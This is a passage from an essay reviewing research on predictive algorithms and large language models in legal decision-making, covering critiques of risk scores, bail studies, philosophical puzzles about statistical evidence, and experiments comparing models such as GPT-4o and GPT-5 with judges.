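Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use that prediction to make decisions about the person. The term covers COMPAS, but not models that imitate officials' past decisions. It also excludes Robodebt, because that system applied a rule that people had written. Wang and colleagues found 47 apparent examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

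The mismatch between construct and target is one of their seven objections. Another is that a correct prediction doesn't tell anyone what to do. A hospital model learned that asthma patients were less likely than others to be readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Giving them less care because of their low scores would have endangered them. The decision can also change the outcome. High bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

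Several of the objections are about accuracy. People's lives are hard to forecast, and a model may do worse in a new place than where its developers trained it. Some American courts use a pretrial tool trained on data in which the rate of violent reoffending was more than ten times the local rate, so its thresholds lead them to detain too many people. The health software company Epic claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a 2021 study found 0.63. People also adapt to a model. One COMPAS question is whether some people deserve rough treatment to send them a message, and a defendant can easily guess the safer answer.

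Their remaining objections concern unequal error rates, such as those in the COMPAS dispute, and appeals. To contest a score properly, a person needs her data, an explanation of the model and someone with time to review it. Providing these would use up much of the money that automation saves.

Wang and colleagues concluded in their 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. The abstract of the 2024 version of *Against Predictive Optimization* makes the milder claim that these problems cause the approach "to fail on its own terms". Wang and colleagues tested seven objections against eight tools, but for many of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes from a similar tool. They also drew the objections from past controversies, so it is less surprising that the objections fit well-known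 tools. Still, putting the burden of justification on developers is reasonable when a developer holds the data and a defendant doesn't. They also wrote 27 questions for applying the argument to a particular tool, which Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future* recommends to developers as well as to campaigners.

### People use proxies too

A judge who decides without a score can't observe future danger either. He infers it from the defendant's record, job, or perhaps posture in court. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased, as Wang and colleagues accept, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could choose whom to release before trial better than judges. A judge may also leave his proxies unstated, whereas a developer has to write down the model's target, and researchers can test it.

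Legislators also use proxies, such as a minimum driving age of 16 as a proxy for maturity. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, "West Dakota", that replaces the age limit with a model of each teenager's accident risk. The model is meant to prevent 15 percent of teenage accidents while licensing more teenagers. Because accidents are rare, the developers train it on speeding violations. Families can't tell when a child will be allowed to drive, and a teenager whom the model rejects can't find out why. The age limit is cruder, but everyone knows it in advance. It is also the law, so an official who refuses a 15-year-old is applying the legal criterion. Northpointe, unlike a legislature, was not elected to decide that rearrest should stand for danger.

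Courts can reject a proxy that an official has chosen without legal authority. European Union law protects people who face a "serious and individual threat" from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. Smuha describes a case in which an authority refused an applicant based on the number of casualties in his region divided by its population. The EU's Court of Justice objected to relying on this single number instead of fully assessing his circumstances. The case involved no algorithm, so the objection would apply to human decisions as well as automated ones.

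Proxies are easiest to defend when the law requires a forecast. A judge who must decide whether a defendant will be violent has to use some proxy, and a tested one may be better than a hunch. Proxies are much harder to defend when the legal question is about a fact that somebody could check. A nurse can find out today whether a patient needs daily therapy, and an official can ask a parent for a missing receipt. In those cases a score may help decide which files to open first, as long as nobody treats it as the answer.

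### Checking a system against the statute

An agency can look for these gaps before it buys or uses a system by listing every legal element beside the variable that stands for it. Wang and colleagues similarly list each tool's construct beside its target. The table below applies the method to nursing care, as if an insurer decided coverage from the estimates in nH Predict's report. UnitedHealth says it does not do this.

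| Legal element | Variable that might stand for it | What a reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation | Estimated intensity of therapy | What her doctor and therapists say she needs now |
| She needs it every day | None, unless the therapy estimate shows frequency | How often she needs treatment this week |
| As a practical matter, she can get it only as an inpatient in a nursing facility | Estimated need for a caregiver, and where similar patients went next | Whether she has help at home and can reach a clinic |
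| No such element | Estimated length of stay | Nothing, because the statute doesn't set a length |

The last row is the most important because the tool's best-known output matches nothing in this part of the statute. A variable that matches no legal element should not influence the result, though it may be useful for planning, and a person needs to decide any element that has no matching variable.

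Where both columns are filled, the agency can measure the gap between them. It could have clinicians decide 200 files without seeing the model's estimates, then count how often their decisions and the estimates disagree, keeping wrongful refusals separate from wrongful approvals. For the invented detention law, the table would put "likely to commit a violent offence" beside "any rearrest", and the agency would find that only 12 of the 120 arrests were for violence. The agency can draw up the table without the model's weights, so trade secrecy doesn't prevent it. The developer only has to disclose what the model predicts and which inputs it uses.

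## Can facts about a group justify a decision about one person?

Even when a model predicts the very outcome a statute makes decisive, such as whether a defendant will come to court, it bases his score on what other defendants did. Many people object to judging an individual this way, though for some questions a formula built from other people's cases is more accurate than an expert who studies the individual.

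### Formulas and experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical and actuarial prediction in a 1954 book. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the facts of a case, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In actuarial, or mechanical, prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or table that gives the same answer no matter who uses it. A parole board could use either method to forecast whether a prisoner will reoffend.

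In 1954, Meehl had only about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They mostly favoured the formulas, and so did later ones. In a 1996 preface, Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the two methods were about equal in most of the others.

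These studies concerned health and behaviour, where researchers could later check what had happened. They are not evidence that a formula would be better at deciding whether a driver took reasonable care, because no later event settles that question.

The finding that untrained people predict reoffending as well as COMPAS also depends on the experiment. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when participants, like judges, got no immediate feedback on their predictions.

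### Jail or release

Bail is a good legal test of Meehl's claim, because a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial mainly has to predict what the defendant would do if released. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of such decisions in New York City. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

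The main obstacle was that court records show how a defendant behaved only if a judge released him. The researchers couldn't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because a judge might have jailed a defendant for a reason missing from the files, such as a threat made in court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg's team used the fact that cases went to judges at random and that some judges were more lenient than others. In a simplified example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because assignment is random, both see much the same mix of people. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, count the 10 that the model rates riskiest as jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so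 the researchers don't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the team ran simulations under several assumptions about what the judges had seen.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, summarises the results. Using the model could have reduced offences, which here meant mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing offences. Either way, it could also have reduced racial disparities. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from all levels of risk instead of jailing the riskiest defendants first. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating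 low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Even a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions would have done better than the judges, probably because it reproduced their habits without their inconsistency.

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to formulas. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a points score calculated from age and criminal record. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of the hearings where the judge hadn't seen it and 24 percent where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not change the rate of wrong decisions. Following it every time would probably have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly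 because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

The Public Safety Assessment is much cruder than Kleinberg's model, so the trial doesn't refute the simulation. But it shows that an agency has to test the formula it plans to use rather than rely on how well formulas have performed in general.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Courts usually don't treat a good statistic as proof, as they would if accuracy were all that mattered. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the best-known illustration in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission.

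The probability that A didn't pay is 501 out of 1,000, or 50.1 percent. In a civil case, a claimant generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers seem to have proved their claim against A. They could prove it equally well against everyone else in the seats. If they won all 1,000 claims at €10 a seat, they would collect €10,000 when people owed them €5,010, and 499 people would pay twice.

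Cohen blamed the rule in mathematical probability that the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so A loses by 50.1% to 49.9% even though neither side has produced any evidence about A. He proposed that courts instead compare the strength of each side's evidence on a scale where both sides can be weak.

In another standard example, a bus causes an accident and the only question is who owned it. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions. In one, a witness identifies the bus as a Blue Bus Company vehicle, and such identifications are right about 70 percent of the time. In the other, nobody saw the bus clearly, but the company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony and typically reject the market-share evidence, although the chance of error is about 30 percent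 in both versions.

*Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945) was a Massachusetts case about harm caused on Main Street by a negligently driven, unidentified bus. The defendant held the only franchise to run a bus line there. The court decided that the "mathematical chances" at most somewhat favoured the claimant, and that this was not enough.

### What the witness adds

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) thought that people want evidence with the right causal connection to the event. In her example, Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in a town, and a taxi whose colour nobody saw forces Mrs Smith off the road. The accident did not cause Red Cab's share of the taxis. But if a bystander had reported that the taxi looked red, a natural explanation would be that it was red. Evidence can also reveal a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party that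 Red Cab held for its drivers that evening.

Thomson accepts some statistical evidence about individuals. If a rejected job applicant shows that the firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, she counts the figures as evidence about his own case, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and his rejection.

Thomson also showed that a higher probability doesn't remove the difficulty. Two men, acting separately, fire shotguns at a hunter, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95 percent. More than two-thirds of the judges in a survey she cites put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 percent or lower, yet most people would hesitate to convict the first man of murder on this evidence. She accepted that a causal link needn't make evidence more reliable,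 so it is hard to say why courts should require one.

Enoch and colleagues offer a more general test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. Someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know that it has lost until she sees the results, however confident she is. Once she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, because the paper would probably have printed her number if she had won. This is so even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that she is wrong.

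The bus case works the same way. If another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still have 70 percent of the market and the court would still blame it, but the witness would probably have described a different bus. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (2015), extend the account to DNA evidence. A DNA match depends on statistics about how rare a profile is, but if the blood had come from someone else, the defendant's profile would probably not have matched.

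Yet Enoch and colleagues justify the suspicion of statistical evidence by how relying on it would affect people's behaviour. If courts held every spectator liable based on attendance figures, a spectator would lose whether she had paid or climbed the fence, so the threat of a lawsuit would give her no reason to pay. They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because rejecting more accurate evidence that wasn't sensitive would make more people suffer wrong verdicts just to respect a distinction in the theory of knowledge.

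The incentive argument works well for the rodeo but less well for the buses. Suppose unidentified buses cause 100 accidents, 70 of them Blue Bus's, and courts always blame the company with the largest share. Blue Bus pays for all 100, so it still saves money by avoiding accidents. The smaller companies pay nothing for their 30 accidents, so they have no financial reason to drive carefully. The argument also has little bearing on whether a patient needs nursing care, since that decision isn't meant to influence her conduct. But it does apply to criminal risk scores, because a defendant can't lower a score that depends on his age and postcode by obeying the law.

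### Is any evidence purely individual?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended the use of statistics in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, arguing that all evidence is ultimately general. A court believes a witness who says the bus was blue because people with normal eyesight, at that distance and in that light, usually get colours right, which is a fact about a group of witnesses rather than about this bus. Enoch and colleagues accept that testimony is statistical in this sense. They add that calling some evidence "about the individual" only renames the puzzle, because a bus company's market share also provides information about the particular bus.

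Schauer's argument means that a defendant can't reject a score merely because it comes from other people's cases. He can still object that it leaves out something important about him, or that it is too uncertain to justify the harm a court would do by relying on it.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, makes a separate criticism of the rodeo example. He argues that a court tries a particular act, so the organisers must specify one of the 501 fraudulent entries. The chance that A made that entry is 1 in 1,000, so the paradox disappears. But this argument depends on how the claim is framed. Cohen's organisers are asking A for the price of A's own seat, and the chance that A never paid for it is still 50.1 percent. Schauer agrees that his criticism doesn't solve the blue bus case, where everyone knows which accident is in dispute.

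He also doubts that courts should always require proof of a specific act. In one of his examples, Susan enters a highway at 9 a.m. and leaves it 130 miles away at 10.45, so she averaged about 74 miles per hour where the limit is 65. She must have been speeding at some point, though nobody knows where. Robodebt's averages proved much less, because a claimant's entitlement depended on which fortnight she earned the money in.

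Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unjust. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that victims suffer a serious wrong when someone in a known group harmed them and they lose their case because they can't prove who. He draws on litigation over medicines and industrial negligence. In a 1980 case before the Supreme Court of California, women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't show which manufacturer had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. The equivalent at the rodeo would be to charge each of the 1,000 spectators €5.01. The organisers would then receive the €5,010 they were owed, but 499 people would pay extra for a seat they had already paid for.

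### The right to be an exception

A rule learned from data will be wrong for some people, usually without anyone knowing which ones. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, conclude that a decision-maker should not presume such a rule fits the person it would harm. They say the decision-maker must first check that the person is not an exception, taking more care when the potential harm is greater. They propose considering individualisation, uncertainty and harm.

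Individualising a decision means taking account of more of the relevant facts about the person. A judge who learns during a hearing that a defendant has dependants can change her mind, but a typical model has fixed inputs and can't use a fact that its training data lacked. Adding inputs helps only up to a point. Suppose a model compares each defendant with similar people among 10,000 past cases. If it sorts them by five age bands, ten kinds of charge and four levels of criminal record, there are 200 groups with an average of 50 people each. Sorting them by 25 neighbourhoods as well reduces the average to two, so the score is more individual but is based on hardly any evidence.

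Some uncertainty also remains however much information a model has, because the future depends on events that haven't happened yet. In Cen and Raghavan's extreme example, someone must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that he will commit murder. Even a prediction based on every fact available at birth couldn't justify confining him.

A decision can violate this right even if nobody can prove it was mistaken. A jailed defendant can't prove that he would have come to court because he never had the chance, which is also why Kleinberg's team couldn't observe this outcome. But he can still show that the judge jailed him on a score without considering whether it fitted him.

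The right is most valuable if officials can recognise exceptions, and the evidence from bail is discouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address did little to predict misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative, but they suggest that training judges on which facts matter would protect defendants more than a general power to disagree with the score.

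Human rules of thumb have exceptions too, but Cen and Raghavan give data-driven rules special attention, partly because of their scale. If one employer wrongly rejects a résumé, the applicant misses out on one job, but if many employers use the same hiring software, she may be rejected by all of them.

### When the group is in the statute

Legislators also sort people into groups, for example by setting a minimum driving age. The age limit is itself the legal criterion, so an official who refuses a licence to a careful 15-year-old makes no legal mistake, however harsh the result. In the rodeo case, the legal criterion is whether A paid, and the attendance figure is only evidence about that. A court that holds A liable when A did pay has therefore made a legal mistake.

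People can also plan around a rule that has been enacted and published. Suppose the rodeo issues tickets and puts up a sign saying that anyone without a ticket at the exit must pay. A spectator who pays and then loses her ticket will still pay twice, but she knew the rule and could have kept the ticket. Under Robodebt, the government gave people no such warning before it demanded payslips from years earlier.

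A legislature could also enact a statistical score, for example by printing a points table in a statute and ordering judges to detain anyone with eight points or more. This would remove two of the objections to the COMPAS scores in Eric Loomis's case, that the formula was secret and that no legislature had chosen the proxy, but a defendant with eight points may still be harmless. Publishing the formula would also give people little warning if it were a model with thousands of decision trees, since hardly anyone could work out the result in advance.

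In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's mandatory death penalty for certain murders, because a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before sentencing anyone to death. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the court extended the principle to life imprisonment without parole for offenders who were under 18 at the time of the crime. Mandatory minimum sentences remain lawful for many lesser crimes, so in American law the right to individual consideration depends more on the severity of the punishment than on whether the rule came from a legislature or from data.

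## Do large language models apply legal rules to facts as judges do?

A large language model can read the law together with a person's whole file, so it can consider facts that a score's developers did not think to include as inputs. Researchers have tested whether models decide as judges do by giving them the same case files that earlier experimenters gave to real judges. Most recent models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Lawyers disagree about whether that is an improvement, which reflects an older debate about how judges should decide. Formalists hold that a judge should decide by the legal rule alone. Realists hold that judges also respond to justice, policy and the parties' circumstances, and many realists think they should.

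### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a general of aiding another army that attacked civilians. The judges had to decide whether a conviction required that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

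The researchers varied the earlier ruling that judges received and the identity of the general. In some judges' version of the ruling, the tribunal did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction. In the others' version it did, which favoured reversal. The general was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The general's later conduct had no bearing on the legal question, except that a judge might conceivably treat remorse as evidence of what he had intended. None of the judges wrote that they had.

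Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. They also compared its decisions with those of 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested later. These are the shares that upheld the conviction when the earlier ruling favoured doing so:

| Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
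| Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |

The law and the general's wartime acts were the same in both rows. Across all four versions, the general's character had a significant effect on the judges and the earlier ruling did not. The students and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o still tended somewhat to uphold convictions when the earlier ruling favoured reversal, perhaps because appeal courts uphold most decisions and its training texts reflect that.

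With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few deciding differently could change any of these percentages. The judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding, which looks like chance. They also had only an hour for the task, and three of them wrote reasons that contradicted their verdicts, while GPT-4o's reasons always matched its decisions.

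### Trying to make a model less formal

Posner and Saran next tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too. Its opinions then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work, but only to dismiss it, and the earlier ruling no longer affected the outcome. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth.

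They also gave it a story by Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate about vehicles in the park, in which five judges with different legal philosophies try trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. Yet when the researchers told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it used the practicalities of modern warfare to argue that the existing law was right.

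GPT-4o's answers depended on how sympathetic the general was only when the prompt asked it to play a legal scholar assessing the trial court's judgment. Posner and Saran consider this closer to the judges' behaviour, but the effect they describe is the opposite of the judges', since GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic.

Posner and Saran repeated the original test 14 times, using newer models as well as GPT-4o at other settings. In 12 of the 14 runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by nearly 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Some newer models responded to sympathy, though not consistently, and in one run Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed these cues because it received summaries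 of the longest documents. But by their own account, the cues were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Kansas or Nebraska

Because a war crimes appeal is not typical of a federal judge's work, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment about a car accident that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the case, Beatrice Parker was badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had already valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the choice between the two states' laws was worth $500,000 to her.

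Rodgers had since moved to either Wyoming or South Dakota, and Parker sued him there. Wyoming has a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that relationship to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. They always put the accident in one state and both homes in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota courts should reach opposite results on the same accident. They also varied which party was more likeable, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. That gave eight versions of the case.

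GPT-5 decided each version 25 times, and in all 200 runs it chose the law that the experimenters considered correct. The judges did so in 32 of 61 decisions, or 52 percent. Combining the likeable and unlikeable versions, their results were:

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both homes in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both homes in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law is correct; 3 of 5 judges chose it | Nebraska law is correct; 7 of 8 judges chose it |
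| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law is correct; 16 of 25 judges chose it | Kansas law is correct; 6 of 23 judges chose it |

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more likeable party. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each followed it in 50 percent, slightly less often than the judges.

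This experiment comes close to the check proposed earlier for the housing benefit claim, in which only the rule changes. For an accident in Kansas, GPT-5 always applied Kansas law in Wyoming and Nebraska law in South Dakota. That is better evidence for the grounds test than a high accuracy score, although the lawyers' briefs also changed with the state and may have helped. GPT-4.1 failed the check because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived, which was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run.

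### The judges and the damages cap

If the judges had always followed the law as the experimenters saw it, 46 percent would have applied Kansas law, which caps compensation, but only 31 percent did. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and Posner and Saran suspect that some judges thought it unjust to cut her compensation by two-thirds. That motive differs from sympathy for a likeable person, because a judge can believe that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation.

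The shortfall in judges applying the cap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran attribute the difference to the discretion each allows. A judge who dislikes the cap has to break a rule to avoid it, but can often avoid it within a standard. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few judges. In Wyoming, four judges applied the cap when five should have, and in South Dakota the shortfall was eight judges out of 48. Klerman and Spamann found no statistically significant difference here, so judges' aversion to the cap remains a hypothesis.

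Two Wyoming judges openly avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception. Others seem to have made a mistake. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who did not choose the law of the shared home, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, because Rodgers had moved, but the standard refers to the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. It also mentioned the cap in seven of those opinions, but none of the 17 judges who reached the same wrong result did.

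Dislike of damages caps is not unusual among American judges. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the cap in Parker's case, holding that it violated the right to a jury trial. The judges who refused to apply the cap in the 2017 and 2018 experiment were still departing from the law at the time, and a model following that law would have awarded Parker $250,000.

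### Were the judges wrong?

Klerman and Spamann recognised a flaw in the comparison between a rule and a standard. Wyoming's firm rule favours the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota's looser standard favours the law of the parties' shared home, so the two differ in content as well as firmness. A judge who believes that the law of the place of the accident should always apply would appear perfectly obedient in Wyoming and perfectly disobedient in South Dakota, even if she respected rules no more than standards. GPT-4.1 shows the reverse pattern, which is ambiguous for the same reason. Separating the effects of content and firmness would require a state with a firm rule favouring the shared home or a loose standard favouring the place of the accident. The Wyoming sample is also small, with 13 judges compared with 48 in South Dakota.

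A more serious problem is that South Dakota's standard may not have one right answer. It comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which lists several factors to weigh, including where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, the parties' home states and the centre of their relationship. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is only "likely" to matter most for damages. Both South Dakota precedents in the file applied the law of the shared home state, but the opposing lawyer could argue that their facts were different.

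One judge chose Kansas law although both parties had lived in Nebraska, because the crash, the rented car and Parker's long hospital treatment were all in Kansas. Klerman and Spamann's scoring counts this as a departure from the law. Posner and Saran aren't sure it was, and think the judge may have used the judgement a standard allows.

The judges' score depends on how many of their South Dakota decisions were legally defensible. If all were, the judges followed the law in 58 of 61 cases, or 95 percent. That is too generous, because 14 judges got the date of the parties' residence wrong. If only the other 12 departures were defensible, the figure is 44 of 61, or 72 percent. GPT-5 scores 100 percent either way, but if both answers were acceptable in South Dakota, its score there would mean that it chose the same one a hundred times.

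The 200 runs are also weaker evidence than decisions by 200 judges would be. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are like asking one person the same question many times. The runs measure how reliable GPT-5 was on this problem but provide little evidence of how it would do on others.

### Law, justice and sentencing

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short written cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The cases set a legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances.

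Katz and Zamir found that people balanced legal rules against justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide justly, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, reduced their formalism somewhat, but they remained far more rigid than the human participants. The models could decide on grounds of justice, but the instruction seemed to determine which consideration counted, whereas a judge normally has to work out how much weight each deserves in the case.

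Katz found a similar difference in work on contracts, which Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* summarises. When the other party faced hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments also varied much less than people did. Many lawyers would welcome such consistency in sentencing, where two judges may give very different sentences for the same crime. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges were. The study therefore suggests that models can sentence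 more accurately than judges.

That conclusion goes too far. Suppose three judges impose sentences of four, six and 14 years. The average is eight years, and the judges miss it by four, two and six years, an average of four. A program that always answered "ten years" without reading the file would miss it by only two. A program can come close to the average just by avoiding extremes, and the average isn't necessarily the right sentence. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and treats the average as a minimal benchmark. Its finding on consistency does not depend on that benchmark.

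### The same question, twenty times

Models can be consistent on cases with a clear answer and inconsistent on hard ones. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used another model to summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side, and changed the names so the tested models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then gave each model every dispute 20 times in identical words, with temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

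A model counted as unstable on a dispute if it did not name the same winner all 20 times it was asked. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users cannot lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 disputes it was tested on. The companies don't publish enough about their systems for outsiders to identify the cause. One possibility is that different computers, or the same ones under different loads, round numbers slightly differently.

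These percentages make the models look less consistent than they are, because a dispute counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. If a model favours one party 95 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 answers agree is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. The test would therefore usually label the model unstable on that dispute, although a litigant would face only a 5 percent chance of getting the unusual answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave almost unanimous answers on an especially large number of disputes.

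A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a dispute over commercial speech, for example, all three models sometimes found that a restriction went further than necessary and sometimes found that it didn't. A reader who saw only one of the opinions could not have known that the next run might favour the other side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's highest court removed from office after he decided a child custody question by tossing a coin.

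The human judges had also disagreed about all 500 disputes, but each judge presumably had a settled view, whereas the models sometimes changed sides when asked the same question again. The models' answers also matched the courts' actual decisions only 46 to 54 percent of the time.

### Newer models and the order of arguments

All the models in that study are now old. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested later ones on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal question, the larger commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave their usual answer between 89 and 97 percent of the time and named the other party the rest of the time. Some instability therefore remains, but the two studies measure stability differently, so their figures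 can't be compared to determine how much it has improved.

Adding lawyers' arguments made the models' decisions less consistent. Suttle and Lillis had other models write a case for each side, then presented the same two arguments in reverse order. Reversing the order changed between 11 and 18 percent of the results for the larger commercial models. For GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, it changed 58 percent, more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Some models consistently favoured the party presented first, or the party presented second. The large commercial models showed no significant bias toward either position, but their answers still depended on the order, which has no legal significance.

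The quality of the advocate mattered as well. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits should have favoured neither advocate. When GPT-5.1 argued against the weaker GPT-4o, it won between 66 and 79 percent of the time with the larger commercial models as judges. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a judge should respond to a good argument. Advocates did slightly better when the researchers gave them the points that the real lawyers had made, which suggests that legal content had some influence. But no human judges heard the same arguments, so the study can't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

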